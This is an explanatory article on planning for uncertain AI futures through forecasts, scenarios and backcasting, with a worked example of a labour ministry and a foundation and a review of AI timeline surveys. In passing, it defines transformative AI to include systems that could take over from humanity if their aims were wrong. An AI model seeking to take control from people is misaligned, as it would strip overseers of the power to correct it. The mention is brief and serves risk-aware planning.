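# Planning for a range of AI futures: forecasts, scenarios and working backwards in policy and philanthropy

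## Why plan for several AI futures, and what working backwards means

Planning for a range of AI futures means preparing a policy or budget for several courses AI could take, rather than only the one that looks most likely. It draws on forecasting, which puts probabilities on events; scenario planning, which describes contrasting futures and tests plans against them; and backcasting, which starts from a described future and reasons back to the present. Governments and foundations have an interest in this kind of planning because they must act early. A law, a retraining scheme or a new research field takes years to build, and nobody knows how capable AI systems will be by the time it is ready.

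In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the American policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that policymakers should ask how to prepare for a range of AI futures instead of when artificial general intelligence will arrive. They define artificial general intelligence as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. They compare this preparation to defence planning, where military planners may dispute the odds of an attack but do not wait for agreement before preparing a response. The review synthesises published forecasts and adds no new data. Language models wrote most of its text under human direction and checking.

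### The basic terms

One question about the future of AI is whether, by 2030, it will do most remote office work, meaning work a person could do entirely through a computer.

A *forecast* states how likely an event or value is, precisely enough for someone to check it later. The office-work question is still too vague to forecast. "Do" could mean that AI systems are able to do the work or that employers have handed it over to them, and "most" could refer to tasks, hours or jobs. Once a forecaster has settled these points, the answer is a probability, such as 15% or 40%, that it will happen by a given date. One way to make the question checkable is to give AI agents real freelance projects and count how many they complete. *Beyond the Hype*, from the United Nations University, describes such a test, in which 2025's agents failed 97% of the time. That result is too old to show how capable agents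 are at the end of 2026.

The wording of a forecasting question can greatly change the answer. The *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* on Metaculus, a site that pools many people's predictions, gives a median forecast that US employment will fall 0.5% by 2030 and 4% by 2035. Employment could fall that little even if AI were able to do far more office work than employers had given it. An *AI timeline* is a forecast in the form of a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated threshold.

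A *scenario* is a coherent description of one way the future could go. Planners use scenarios to test their plans, not to predict the future. In one scenario, new firms built around AI take over most office work by 2029 while older firms shed staff slowly. In another, the systems are just as capable, but banks and public offices are not allowed to use them without a human signature. *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) sets out four scenarios for 2030, none of which has to be likely. In *Polyscene*, Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) call a scenario plausible if it can happen, and treat every scenario in a set as equally plausible.

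*Backcasting* means starting from a described future and working backwards to the steps needed to reach it. For example, a planner might assume that AI does most remote office work at the end of 2030, then ask what must already be true in 2029 and in 2028. Computing must have become cheap enough, for instance, and employers must have become willing to hand over whole jobs. At this stage, the planner doesn't consider how likely the end state is.

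RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines *deep uncertainty* as, essentially, a situation in which people cannot agree on which model describes how outcomes arise, how to value those outcomes, or how likely they are. The office-work question involves all three disagreements. Economists can disagree about whether cheap AI labour raises demand for the human part of a job or removes it. Some people would see a shorter working week as a gain, and others as lost income. On probabilities, Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies strategy for AI risk, points to a Forecasting Research Institute tournament in which subject experts and skilled general forecasters debated for months. Their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI did not converge.

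### Why a single expected path misleads

The most likely future can still have less than an even chance of happening. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows this with a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for expecting transformative AI soon. Ord counts AI as transformative if it is capable of dramatic, civilisational change, such as AI that could take over from humanity if its aims were wrong, or that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Divided by US presidential term, Kokotajlo's forecast gives a 28% chance of reaching transformative AI in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. On this forecast, a ministry that plans only for the next term, the most likely one, has a 65% chance of being wrong.

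That matters because the plan often works less well at other dates. A retraining scheme that opens in 2030 comes too late for someone who lost a job in 2028, and a foundation that has spent everything by 2032 has nothing left for 2040. Ord advises holding broad timelines rather than short or long ones.

A detailed path also has many steps, and the whole path can be improbable even when each step is fairly probable. Pierre Wack, who led scenario planning at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell in the 1970s, built one of his scenarios to show this. It described a future in which oil supply kept up with demand, and his team called it the "three miracles". Shell's exploration staff gave a 30% chance of finding the necessary reserves in any one oil province, but only a very small chance of finding them in all provinces. (With five provinces and independent odds, the chance would be about 0.2%.) The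 scenario also required producing countries to run down their reserves to suit consumers, and it required that no war or accident interrupt supply. According to Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, Shell's managers had been drilling, building refineries and ordering tankers as if all this would happen.

A good scenario can be a poor forecast. The story *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and his co-authors published in April 2025, placed its decisive events in 2027, although Kokotajlo's median at the time was 2028 and co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. Some readers of Ord's essay thought this misleading. One of the story's authors replied that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, and that the most likely year is a fair choice if the writers are open about it. Another reader offered the analogy of a project whose listed steps add up to four months but which should be expected to take six,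 because something usually causes a delay. A story in which every step goes as expected leaves out those delays.

Single forecasts work well much of the time, and Wack thought this made them dangerous, because they fail when conditions change, which is when planners most need them. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters was that US output would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it fell by 1.8%. Expectations about AI have also changed abruptly. Sarma and colleagues note that the median date by which AI researchers expected machines to outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between two large surveys a year apart.

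Public predictions about AI also differ widely. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Farsight's *Dario World* starts from this claim to question such predictions. A scheme sized for the Metaculus median could not cope with the unemployment Amodei describes, while one sized for his prediction would be far too large if the median proved right.

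Planners who accept a wide range of timelines need not divide their effort evenly across it. One commenter on Ord's essay broadly agreed with him but still argued that most people should work on short timelines, because effort makes more difference there and carries over fairly well if AI comes later. The commenter may be right, but the argument requires comparing several futures, which a planner who considers only one cannot do. Uncertainty is not a reason to do nothing, either. The interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) describes it as a mistake to treat "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual.

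### Where the methods came from

RAND began in 1946 as a research body working for the US Air Force. Its best-known analyst, Herman Kahn, wrote scenarios of nuclear war. *The Methodological Basis for Low Carbon Scenarios* (Hughes, 2011) reports that he is said to have borrowed the word "scenario" from the film industry. Meanwhile, La Prospective, a French school that Gaston Berger founded in 1957, described futures that the state might wish to build. Scenarios reached business through Wack and his colleague Ted Newland, who in 1967 joined an exercise that Kahn led at his Hudson Institute. By September 1972 Wack's team was presenting Shell's top management with scenarios in which oil supply was disrupted in 1975, but the embargo came in the autumn of 1973. Backcasting began separately in energy research. John Robinson proposed it in a 1982 article on energy policy, and *Futures under glass*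 (Robinson, 1990) extended it to national environment and development problems over 20 to 100 years.

Shell is the standard example of successful scenario planning, but the evidence for its success is weaker than its fame suggests. Wack himself reports that no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were acting on the 1972 scenarios in the following months. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on the scenario archives, treats the later accounts as partly myth. It finds that Shell also used scenarios to persuade governments and the public that oil companies had a lasting role.

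### Wanted, feared and merely plausible futures

A planner can work backwards from any future, but the choice of future changes the plan. Robinson's method and the French school began with a future that somebody wanted, so they produced a list of things to bring about and people to persuade. In *Backcasting*, on the Blog of the APA, Leif Thomas Olsen adds that planners must design incentives for each group whose behaviour has to change, and he recommends a target at least eight to ten years away. The end of 2030 is only four years from the end of 2026, so a planner working backwards from it may find that some necessary step should have started already.

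Kahn argued that studying a nuclear war in detail, a future everyone feared, could show which civil preparations would help more people survive it and which diplomatic moves would calm a crisis or make it worse. For AI, Convergence Analysis calls descriptions of the paths to catastrophe "threat models" and descriptions of the paths that avoid it "theories of victory". It suggests that theories of victory may be more useful for judging strategies, since aiming at one outcome is simpler than avoiding many. That seems right for drawing up a plan, but it is a less convincing reason to neglect the feared futures, because a plan with a single route to success gives little help once that route closes.

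Some futures are worth tracing back even if nobody especially wants or fears them. The futurist Andy Hines and his colleagues took scenarios for 2090, including collapse, and worked back to 2060 and then to 2035. They then forecast forwards from 2035 to 2060 and compared the two versions for plausibility. This method produces a picture of the world partway to each scenario. A ministry could use it to work out what 2028 would look like if AI progress were about to stall, and how that would differ from a brief pause.

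### Who plans this way for AI

Government foresight units, including the UK's, have written sets of AI scenarios, as has the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Officials need scenarios different enough to expose a weak policy, and they need to know how early they must start work on legislation. The OECD's scenarios must also be usable by members that disagree about which AI future is best. RAND's approach is closer to contingency planning. Sarma and colleagues want agencies to decide in advance what would make them reconsider, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research.

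Forecasting institutes need questions with clear answers, and scenarios can help them find the ones worth asking. Large funders such as Coefficient Giving need to know where an extra dollar would do the most good. These groups overlap; for example, staff of the OECD, the European Commission and several foundations advised Metaculus on its employment forecasts. But according to the RAND review, decision-makers who accept the same forecasts can still choose differently because their values, powers and tolerance for risk differ.

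### The order of the work

Working backwards begins with the decision, before any prediction. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, defends a similar approach, in which analysts test a proposed strategy against many futures instead of starting, as is usual, by seeking the right forecast.

1. Fix the decision, its date, and the event or quantity to forecast.
2. Estimate how likely each pace of AI progress is.
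3. Build a few contrasting scenarios from the *critical uncertainties*, factors that matter greatly and whose course is unknown.
4. Make *conditional forecasts*: forecasts of jobs, growth or harm on the assumption that a given scenario happens.
5. Work backwards to the necessary steps, allowing for *lead time*, the time between starting a measure and its taking effect.
6. Look for a *robust option*, one that does acceptably well in every scenario, and compare *regret*, the shortfall from the best choice for each.
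7. Divide the money, weighing probability against *leverage*, the difference an extra unit of money or effort makes if a scenario comes about.
8. Choose *indicators*, measures that shift the scenarios' probabilities, and *triggers*, preset levels that start a review or a measure.
9. Check whether any of this changed the decision.

### A ministry and a funder

An invented example with round figures shows how the steps fit together. The labour minister of a country with 10 million workers must choose among three options by 31 December 2026. Two million of those workers have office jobs that they could do entirely remotely. The minister can leave the existing unemployment insurance and retraining alone, or build a new scheme of income support and retraining for office workers, which would take two years to open. The third option, which is cheaper than building the full scheme, is to spend a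 year on the legal and technical groundwork and then stop. The minister could finish the scheme later, which would take one more year.

A private foundation has $100 million and the same deadline. It wants to limit the harm that AI does to the public. It cannot pass laws, and it cannot pay benefits because its whole budget would come to only $50 for each remote-capable worker. It can fund research, pay for a policy team that could start advising governments within months, train specialists who would need four years before they were useful, or keep some of the money for later.

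Suppose AI does most remote office work by the end of 2030. If the minister starts the full scheme now, it opens at the end of 2028. If the minister waits two years for better evidence, it opens at the end of 2030, when most of the change has already happened. With the groundwork done, the minister could wait until the end of 2029 and still open the scheme at the end of 2030. The foundation's specialists would start training in January 2027 and be ready in January 2031. They would miss the change in this future, but if it came in 2035 instead, they would have four years of experience.

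## Fixing the decision and the thing to be forecast

A planner who starts from the decision asks who is choosing, between which options and by when, and then looks for the belief about AI that would change the choice. The question people most often ask about the future of AI is when AGI will arrive, but the answer wouldn't help the minister or the foundation much. If it were 2034, the minister still wouldn't know whether office workers would lose their jobs before then or long after.

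A planner could forecast many things. Convergence Analysis borrows the term *strategic parameters* from the governance researcher Matthijs Maas for features of the world that determine which measures are suitable, such as how soon transformative AI arrives and how hard it is to make safe. One actor may be able to change a feature that another has to take as given. A small country's labour ministry cannot change the pace of AI progress, but a government with authority over a leading AI company perhaps can.

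### From the decision to the question

The full scheme would open at the end of 2028 if the minister builds it now, or at the end of 2030 after a two-year wait. The choice therefore matters mainly to people who lose their jobs in 2029 and 2030, and the minister needs to know how many there will be.

The minister also needs to know how likely heavy losses must be before building now is worthwhile. Suppose that building now costs $400 million more than waiting. Suppose too that having the scheme open in time would spare 200,000 workers losses of $10,000 each, or $2 billion in total. If *p* is the chance of job losses on that scale, building now pays on average when *p* × $2 billion is more than $400 million, which means when *p* is above 20%. (A cautious minister might act at a lower figure, and the groundwork option complicates the sum.)

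A forecaster who moves the minister's estimate from 50% to 90% removes a lot of uncertainty but doesn't change the decision, while moving the estimate from 15% to 25% would change the decision. *CruxBench* (2026), which tests how well language models pick out useful questions about future events, draws on earlier work that makes the same point, that ranking questions by how much uncertainty they remove can give a different order from ranking them by how much they improve decisions.

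The template below sets out both decisions.

| | Ministry | Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The labour minister | The foundation's board |
| Options | Leave existing support alone; build the full scheme; do the groundwork and stop | Fund research; pay for a policy team; train specialists; keep money for later |
| Deadline | 31 December 2026 | 31 December 2026 |
| Period that matters | 2029 and 2030 | Up to January 2031, when the specialists would be ready |
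| Belief that would change the choice | The chance of heavy office job losses in that period: above 20% favours building now | The chance that AI can do most remote office work before the specialists are ready: a high chance favours the policy team, a low one favours training |
| Question to forecast | In any quarter of 2029 or 2030, will there be at least 200,000 more unemployed people whose last job was remote-capable office work than in the last quarter of 2026? | By 31 December 2030, will AI agents complete more than half of a fixed, secret sample of remote office projects, to the clients' satisfaction and for less than people charge? |
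| What settles it | The national labour force survey | A published report by independent testers |

The ministry's question does not mention AI, because nobody could reliably check which job losses AI had caused, and a laid-off worker needs an income whatever the cause. (The cause does matter for retraining, because jobs lost in a recession may come back.) The minister makes AI a condition of the forecast by asking how likely such losses are if AI can do most office work, and how likely if it cannot.

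The foundation asks about AI's abilities instead of jobs because some harms could begin before employers adopt the technology. Its threshold is still a rough guide. Sarma and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology or persuasion could come before AGI, however AGI is defined. A foundation that mainly feared engineered diseases should therefore choose a threshold in biology.

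### Capability, deployment and change in society

The two questions concern different stages in the arrival of AI. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. *Capability existence* begins when a system first has a given capability, probably inside the company that developed it. *Operational deployment* is when the capability is part of widely used products or workflows but has not yet had broad effects. *Societal transformation* begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics on a significant scale.

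Computer scientists usually forecast when AI will reach a given capability, while economists usually forecast when it will transform the economy. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software can spread much faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Sufficiently capable AI might also help with its own deployment, so past delays are a poor guide to future ones.

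Sarma and colleagues match kinds of policy to these stages. Security policy should respond to capability, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy it. Governments therefore need to test systems before release and should plan for the shorter of the plausible timelines. But a test result alone is not enough to decide the response, because practical obstacles may stop attackers from using what a model can do.

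Labour policy can respond to observed economic effects, such as job losses and changes in wages, but only if the ministry already has a scheme to activate. Setting one up takes years of legal and administrative work. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge this, and it limits how far their rule can help the minister. The minister can wait for unemployment to rise before starting payments, but has to decide whether to build the scheme before then, using a forecast.

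Sarma and colleagues think support for research and innovation should not depend on AI's capability or its economic effects. Research programmes and training skilled people take years, and stopping and restarting them with each new forecast is costly. That is sensible advice for a government with a permanent research budget, but it doesn't settle the foundation's choice. Specialists who need four years of training are much less useful if the change comes in three, and Sarma and colleagues accept that many preparations would not be ready in time on the shortest timelines.

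### What definitions do to the dates

In wargames in 2024, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Definitions affect forecasts just as strongly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known evidence, an October 2023 survey answered by 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues.

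Each researcher answered one of two versions of a question about when machines would outperform people at everything. One version was about *high-level machine intelligence*, the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other was about *full automation of labour*, the point when machines could be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. Since occupations are made up of tasks, machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, yet the dates are 69 years apart.

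The gap appears in the raw survey answers, so curve-fitting did not create it. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports what some respondents answered when asked for the chance that machines would reach the threshold within 20 years. The median answer was 30% when the threshold covered every task and 2% when it covered every occupation.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ so much. Only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about all occupations had first given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious. In their preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that some respondents may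 have considered physical work only when asked about occupations, or may have taken "automation" to mean that employers had actually adopted the machines.

Sarma and colleagues also describe the 2116 estimate as requiring both capability and economic deployment. But both versions told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption," so a ministry should not use the 69 years as an estimate of the delay between capability and deployment.

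The form of the answer also matters. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed dates, and the other half gave dates for fixed probabilities. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% point was 34 years away in the first format and 17 in the second. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, explains in its *FAQ* that it keeps several wordings because answers in earlier rounds were sensitive to them.

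The online critique *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* describes an even larger effect in a 2023 Forecasting Research Institute survey on human extinction. The median estimate was 5% when people answered in percentages, and about 750,000 times lower when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the odds of a lightning strike.

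Adamczewski responds to the gap between the dates for tasks and occupations by pooling the answers to both questions. Together with a different way of averaging the answers, this gives a median of 2073. He argues that readers will remember only one number anyway, and that offering two lets them choose the one they like. He found seven citing articles that reported either result, and six of them gave only the date for tasks. Pooling makes such selective reporting harder, but the pooled date doesn't answer either question, and a planner with a particular decision to make is better off choosing the definition that fits it.

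The differences between 2047, 2073 and 2116 don't matter to the minister, because all three dates fall long after 2030. The early end of the forecast is more useful. The chance reached 10% by 2027 when the question was about tasks, but not until 2037 when it was about occupations. A minister willing to act on a 10% chance by 2030 would have built the scheme based on the tasks forecast but not the occupations forecast.

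These dates don't show what researchers expect now, at the end of 2026, because the survey is three years old and its forecasts were already moving quickly. The date for occupations had come forward by 48 years since the 2022 round. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, discusses a later survey in which half the participants expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. But they were a different group, roughly junior AI professionals with views common among people who work on AI safety, so comparing the two surveys cannot show how far opinion in the whole field has moved.

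### Why decision-makers leave forecasts unused

A well-worded forecast can still be of little use. According to Sarma and colleagues, decision-makers underuse forecasts partly because a bare probability does not show how their decisions would affect the outcome. An official who learns only that an event has a 20% chance of happening cannot tell whether a new law would lower that chance to 10% or leave it unchanged.

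A forecast can help someone who cannot change the outcome, as a monsoon forecast can help a farmer. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) shows mathematically that, if farmers face sufficiently varied decisions, a well-calibrated forecast that contains new information benefits at least one of them. Similarly, the probability of job losses alone is useful to the minister because the scheme is meant to soften the losses, not prevent them. But the minister also needs to know how much the scheme would help, which that probability does not show.

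As a remedy, Sarma and colleagues propose conditional questions, which are about what would happen under different choices. The foundation could ask how likely its government is to require safety tests for powerful AI by the end of 2029 if the foundation pays for a policy team, and how likely if it does not. Answers of 13% and 10% would mean that the team raises the probability by three percentage points. The $10,000 per worker in the minister's calculation comes from the same kind of comparison, between workers' losses with the scheme open and with it closed.

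The question should ask forecasters to imagine the same circumstances with and without the grant. Foundations may tend to fund policy teams where new laws already look likely, so a forecaster could otherwise give a new law a higher chance with the grant than without it, even if the team would achieve nothing.

A condition can also be an event that the planner doesn't control. In a pilot study that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, skilled general forecasters gave an 8% chance that, in the next few years, six years' worth of AI progress would happen in two. Estimates rose to 18% assuming that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. A forecast like this helps a planner decide what to watch, but it doesn't show whether any particular measure would work.

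### How a badly chosen question shows itself

Some questions have a threshold that nobody can check. If AGI means AI that can do "most economically valuable work", people can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it qualifies. The 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used a firmer threshold, requiring machines to outperform the median paid worker on more than 90% of the economically relevant tasks in O\*NET, a database of occupations. Where some judgement is unavoidable, the question can at least specify who decides. In Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised*, the question's author and two AI experts settle disputes by majority vote.

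Another mistake is to forecast beyond the life of the decision. A simple test is to move the forecast by ten years and see whether the plan changes. Whether the minister should build now or wait two years depends on whether AI office workers arrive in 2030 or 2040, but not on whether they arrive in 2040 or 2050.

Planners may also choose a question because it is easy to resolve. The computing used to train a model, for example, is comparatively easy to observe but does not determine what the model can do. Sarma and colleagues suspect that the dates on forecasting sites are too early because the questions need concrete criteria, and a narrower target is easier to reach. An old snapshot of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* gives a median of October 2027 for a "weakly general" system, compared with July 2032 for a "general" one.

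A forecasting question shows this fault when it resolves and nobody does anything differently, which invites the criticism that forecasting has no clear problem to solve. AI systems have passed professional exams and reached the top of benchmarks meant to last for years, but Sarma and colleagues observe that none of these milestones on its own changed policy dramatically. Planners can guard against this by writing down what they would do for each possible answer before anyone makes a forecast.

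The ministry's own question has a mild form of the same fault. Labour force surveys generally count people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, so the figure would miss office workers who had given up looking or taken worse-paid jobs. The minister can still use the question, but should note beside it what the figure misses and consider acting at a lower probability than 20%.

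## Estimating how likely each pace of progress is

The foundation wants to estimate the probability that AI agents will be able to complete more than half of a sample of remote office projects by the end of 2030. To do this, it has to combine other people's forecasts, most of which answer slightly different questions, and forecasters have an uneven record on AI.

### Where the probabilities come from

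AI specialists know why a task is hard for machines and what the companies are trying next, but few have practice making numerical forecasts. *Superforecasters*, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, do have that practice, though usually on questions about politics or economics. The evidence so far does not show that either group is clearly better at forecasting AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores a 2022 tournament on existential risk in which both groups took part. On short-run questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own field were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but neither did better than simple algorithms.

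Most of the evidence for superforecasters' skill also comes from short periods. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, which found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. The foundation needs a forecast for four years ahead and would also like one for 20 years ahead.

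Prediction platforms such as Metaculus publish up-to-date forecasts that anyone can read for free, but these forecasts can change a lot. In about five years, Metaculus's average forecast of the time left until AGI fell from about 50 years to about five, according to a chart in *Broad Timelines*. Some of that fall was a sensible response to news. But people who forecast events in 2045 will wait almost 20 years to learn whether they were right, so they get little of the feedback that makes them good at shorter-term questions.

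AI systems now offer a cheap alternative. In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. In July, an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute had already suggested that AI matched superforecasters on the institute's own changing set of questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that this analysis compares the latest AI with human forecasts from 2024. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to the Metaculus Cup, where people and AIs competed directly.

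AI forecasters seem weaker on conditional questions, which planners particularly need. They did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Institute tested them about a year earlier. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialists still thought they were worse than top superforecasters on such questions.

Another approach is to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative system, perhaps by comparison with the human brain, and then when cheaper chips, better algorithms and larger budgets will put that much within reach. The best-known example is Bio Anchors, which Ajeya Cotra wrote for the funder now called Coefficient Giving. Such a model exposes its assumptions to criticism, but a reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten objected that one badly estimated parameter can ruin the whole project.

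An error in the estimate of required computation shifts the predicted date more when computing power grows slowly. Suppose the estimate is 1,000 times too high. The predicted date will be three years too late if the effective computing power of the largest training runs grows tenfold each year, and ten years too late if it only doubles each year.

Trend extrapolation needs fewer assumptions about what intelligence requires. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses it to forecast an *automated coder*, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, start from *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

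months to go = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. On these estimates, the automated coder would arrive in May 2028, which is 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, after August 2026.

The result depends heavily on the present uplift, which nobody knows well. Anthropic's staff put it at about 4 in an internal survey, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. A study by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thinks these figures are too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2 gives a date of May 2029.

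The group also extrapolates from AI companies' revenue and from the length of tasks AI can complete. All three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and his co-authors found somewhat encouraging. But the methods feed into the same larger model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's three-year panel is the most systematic source of expert probabilities. Its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), says that little systematic work had covered the full range of expert and public views about AI. The panel has 339 experts, about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists and people from industry and policy research. Panelists answer new questions roughly every month and explain their forecasts.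 Because the Institute can ask the same people the same question again, it can tell a change of opinion from a change in who replied.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's forecasts from April and May 2026. To count as AGI, a commercial system must outperform professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel will agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

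Those dates leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. Multiplying each probability by 80% gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. This is rough, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. The overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s, several years after the 2050 date that a newspaper would probably quote. The foundation's threshold requires less ability than the panel's, so the foundation's date should be earlier.

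The medians also don't show how widely the experts disagreed. The most optimistic quarter of the panel gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040, while the most pessimistic quarter gave 30% or less (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

The panel's views have changed slowly. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panellists forecast AI's importance in 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an eight and agriculture a nine. Among those who answered both times, the average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

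One of the panel's earliest questions led to a dispute that affects how its answer should be quoted. The question described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI capabilities by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, but rarely finds new ways to solve hard problems. In the rapid scenario, it outperforms any software engineer, compresses years of research into days or weeks, and independently develops new cures for cancer. Respondents predicted what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. The experts' average was 23% for rapid and 28% for slow. The Institute announced the first figure as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

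Critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose one forecaster is sure that progress will fall between moderate and rapid, and that 30% of the panel will call it rapid. Another thinks there is a 30% chance that the whole panel will call it rapid and a 70% chance that nobody will. Both could answer 30%, though the first sees no chance that a majority will call it rapid. Critics also complained that even the slow scenario required a lot of progress, and respondents had no slower option.

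A co-author of the survey, who was not speaking officially for the Institute, replied that "best match" also covers outcomes slower than the slow scenario or faster than the rapid one. Some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. More scenarios would have made the survey more tiring, and other questions put to the panel cover the extremes. Asking about a later vote also lets the Institute reward accurate answers where no objective test exists. The co-author at first defended calling the results probabilities, as long as the words "best matching" were included.

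In December 2025 the Institute changed its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The correction was right, but the earlier reading had already spread, and Wladawsky-Berger's blog post that month still gave a 23% chance. Planners should not use the figure as the probability of fast progress. The lack of a slower option seems a smaller problem, except for planners who want to know the chance that AI stalls. The 2026 question about AGI also depends on a vote, but it asks how likely a majority is, so its answer is a probability.

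### Ord's case for a broad distribution

Ord treats the disagreement between forecasters as evidence. By March 2026, when Ord made this argument, Amodei had said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything was most likely to come in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Anyone who accepts only a narrow range of dates near either end must think the other side is very unlikely to be closer to the truth. Ord finds that unreasonable when the people who disagree are well informed and come from different fields.

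He also points out that many individual forecasters are very uncertain themselves, including some known for short timelines. Kokotajlo, for example, was then forecasting when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He thought 2028 was the single most likely year, but gave only a 27% chance that it would happen by then. His median was later, at 2030, because his forecast had a long tail of later years, with a tenth of the probability beyond 2050.

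Ord's own forecast, for transformative AI as he defines it, has a similar shape but is broader, with a median of 2038. He gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving within three years, about a 20% chance of arriving within five, and a 10% chance of taking more than 100.

The argument from disagreement works best if each side is about equally likely to be right. If one side's forecasts have repeatedly been more accurate, they deserve more weight, and the distribution should narrow or shift. A very broad forecast is also hard to prove wrong. Ord's range, for example, includes both 2031 and 2090 as years when AI could transform the world. That makes the range a safe basis for a plan, but the planner still has to know how the probability is spread within it.

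### How the forecasts changed during 2026

Several forecasters have revised their timelines substantially since *AI 2027* came out. Its authors moved their dates later during 2025. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that helped with the original timelines, reports that by January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AI that could take over coding was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. The authors then moved their dates earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder at mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027.

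The table lists the August forecasts alongside Ord's, Kokotajlo's earlier one and the panel's. The forecasts use different thresholds, so their dates are not directly comparable.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Threshold | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | By March 2026 | As good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 2027 to after 2050 (80%) |
| Ord | March 2026 | Able to take over, and doubling the rate of progress | 2038 | 3 to 100 years away (80%) |
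| Median expert on the panel | Spring 2026 | AGI that most of the panel recognises, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | 2039 to 2065 (50%) |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 (80%) |
| Halstead | August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 (80%) |
| Lifland | August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 (80%) |

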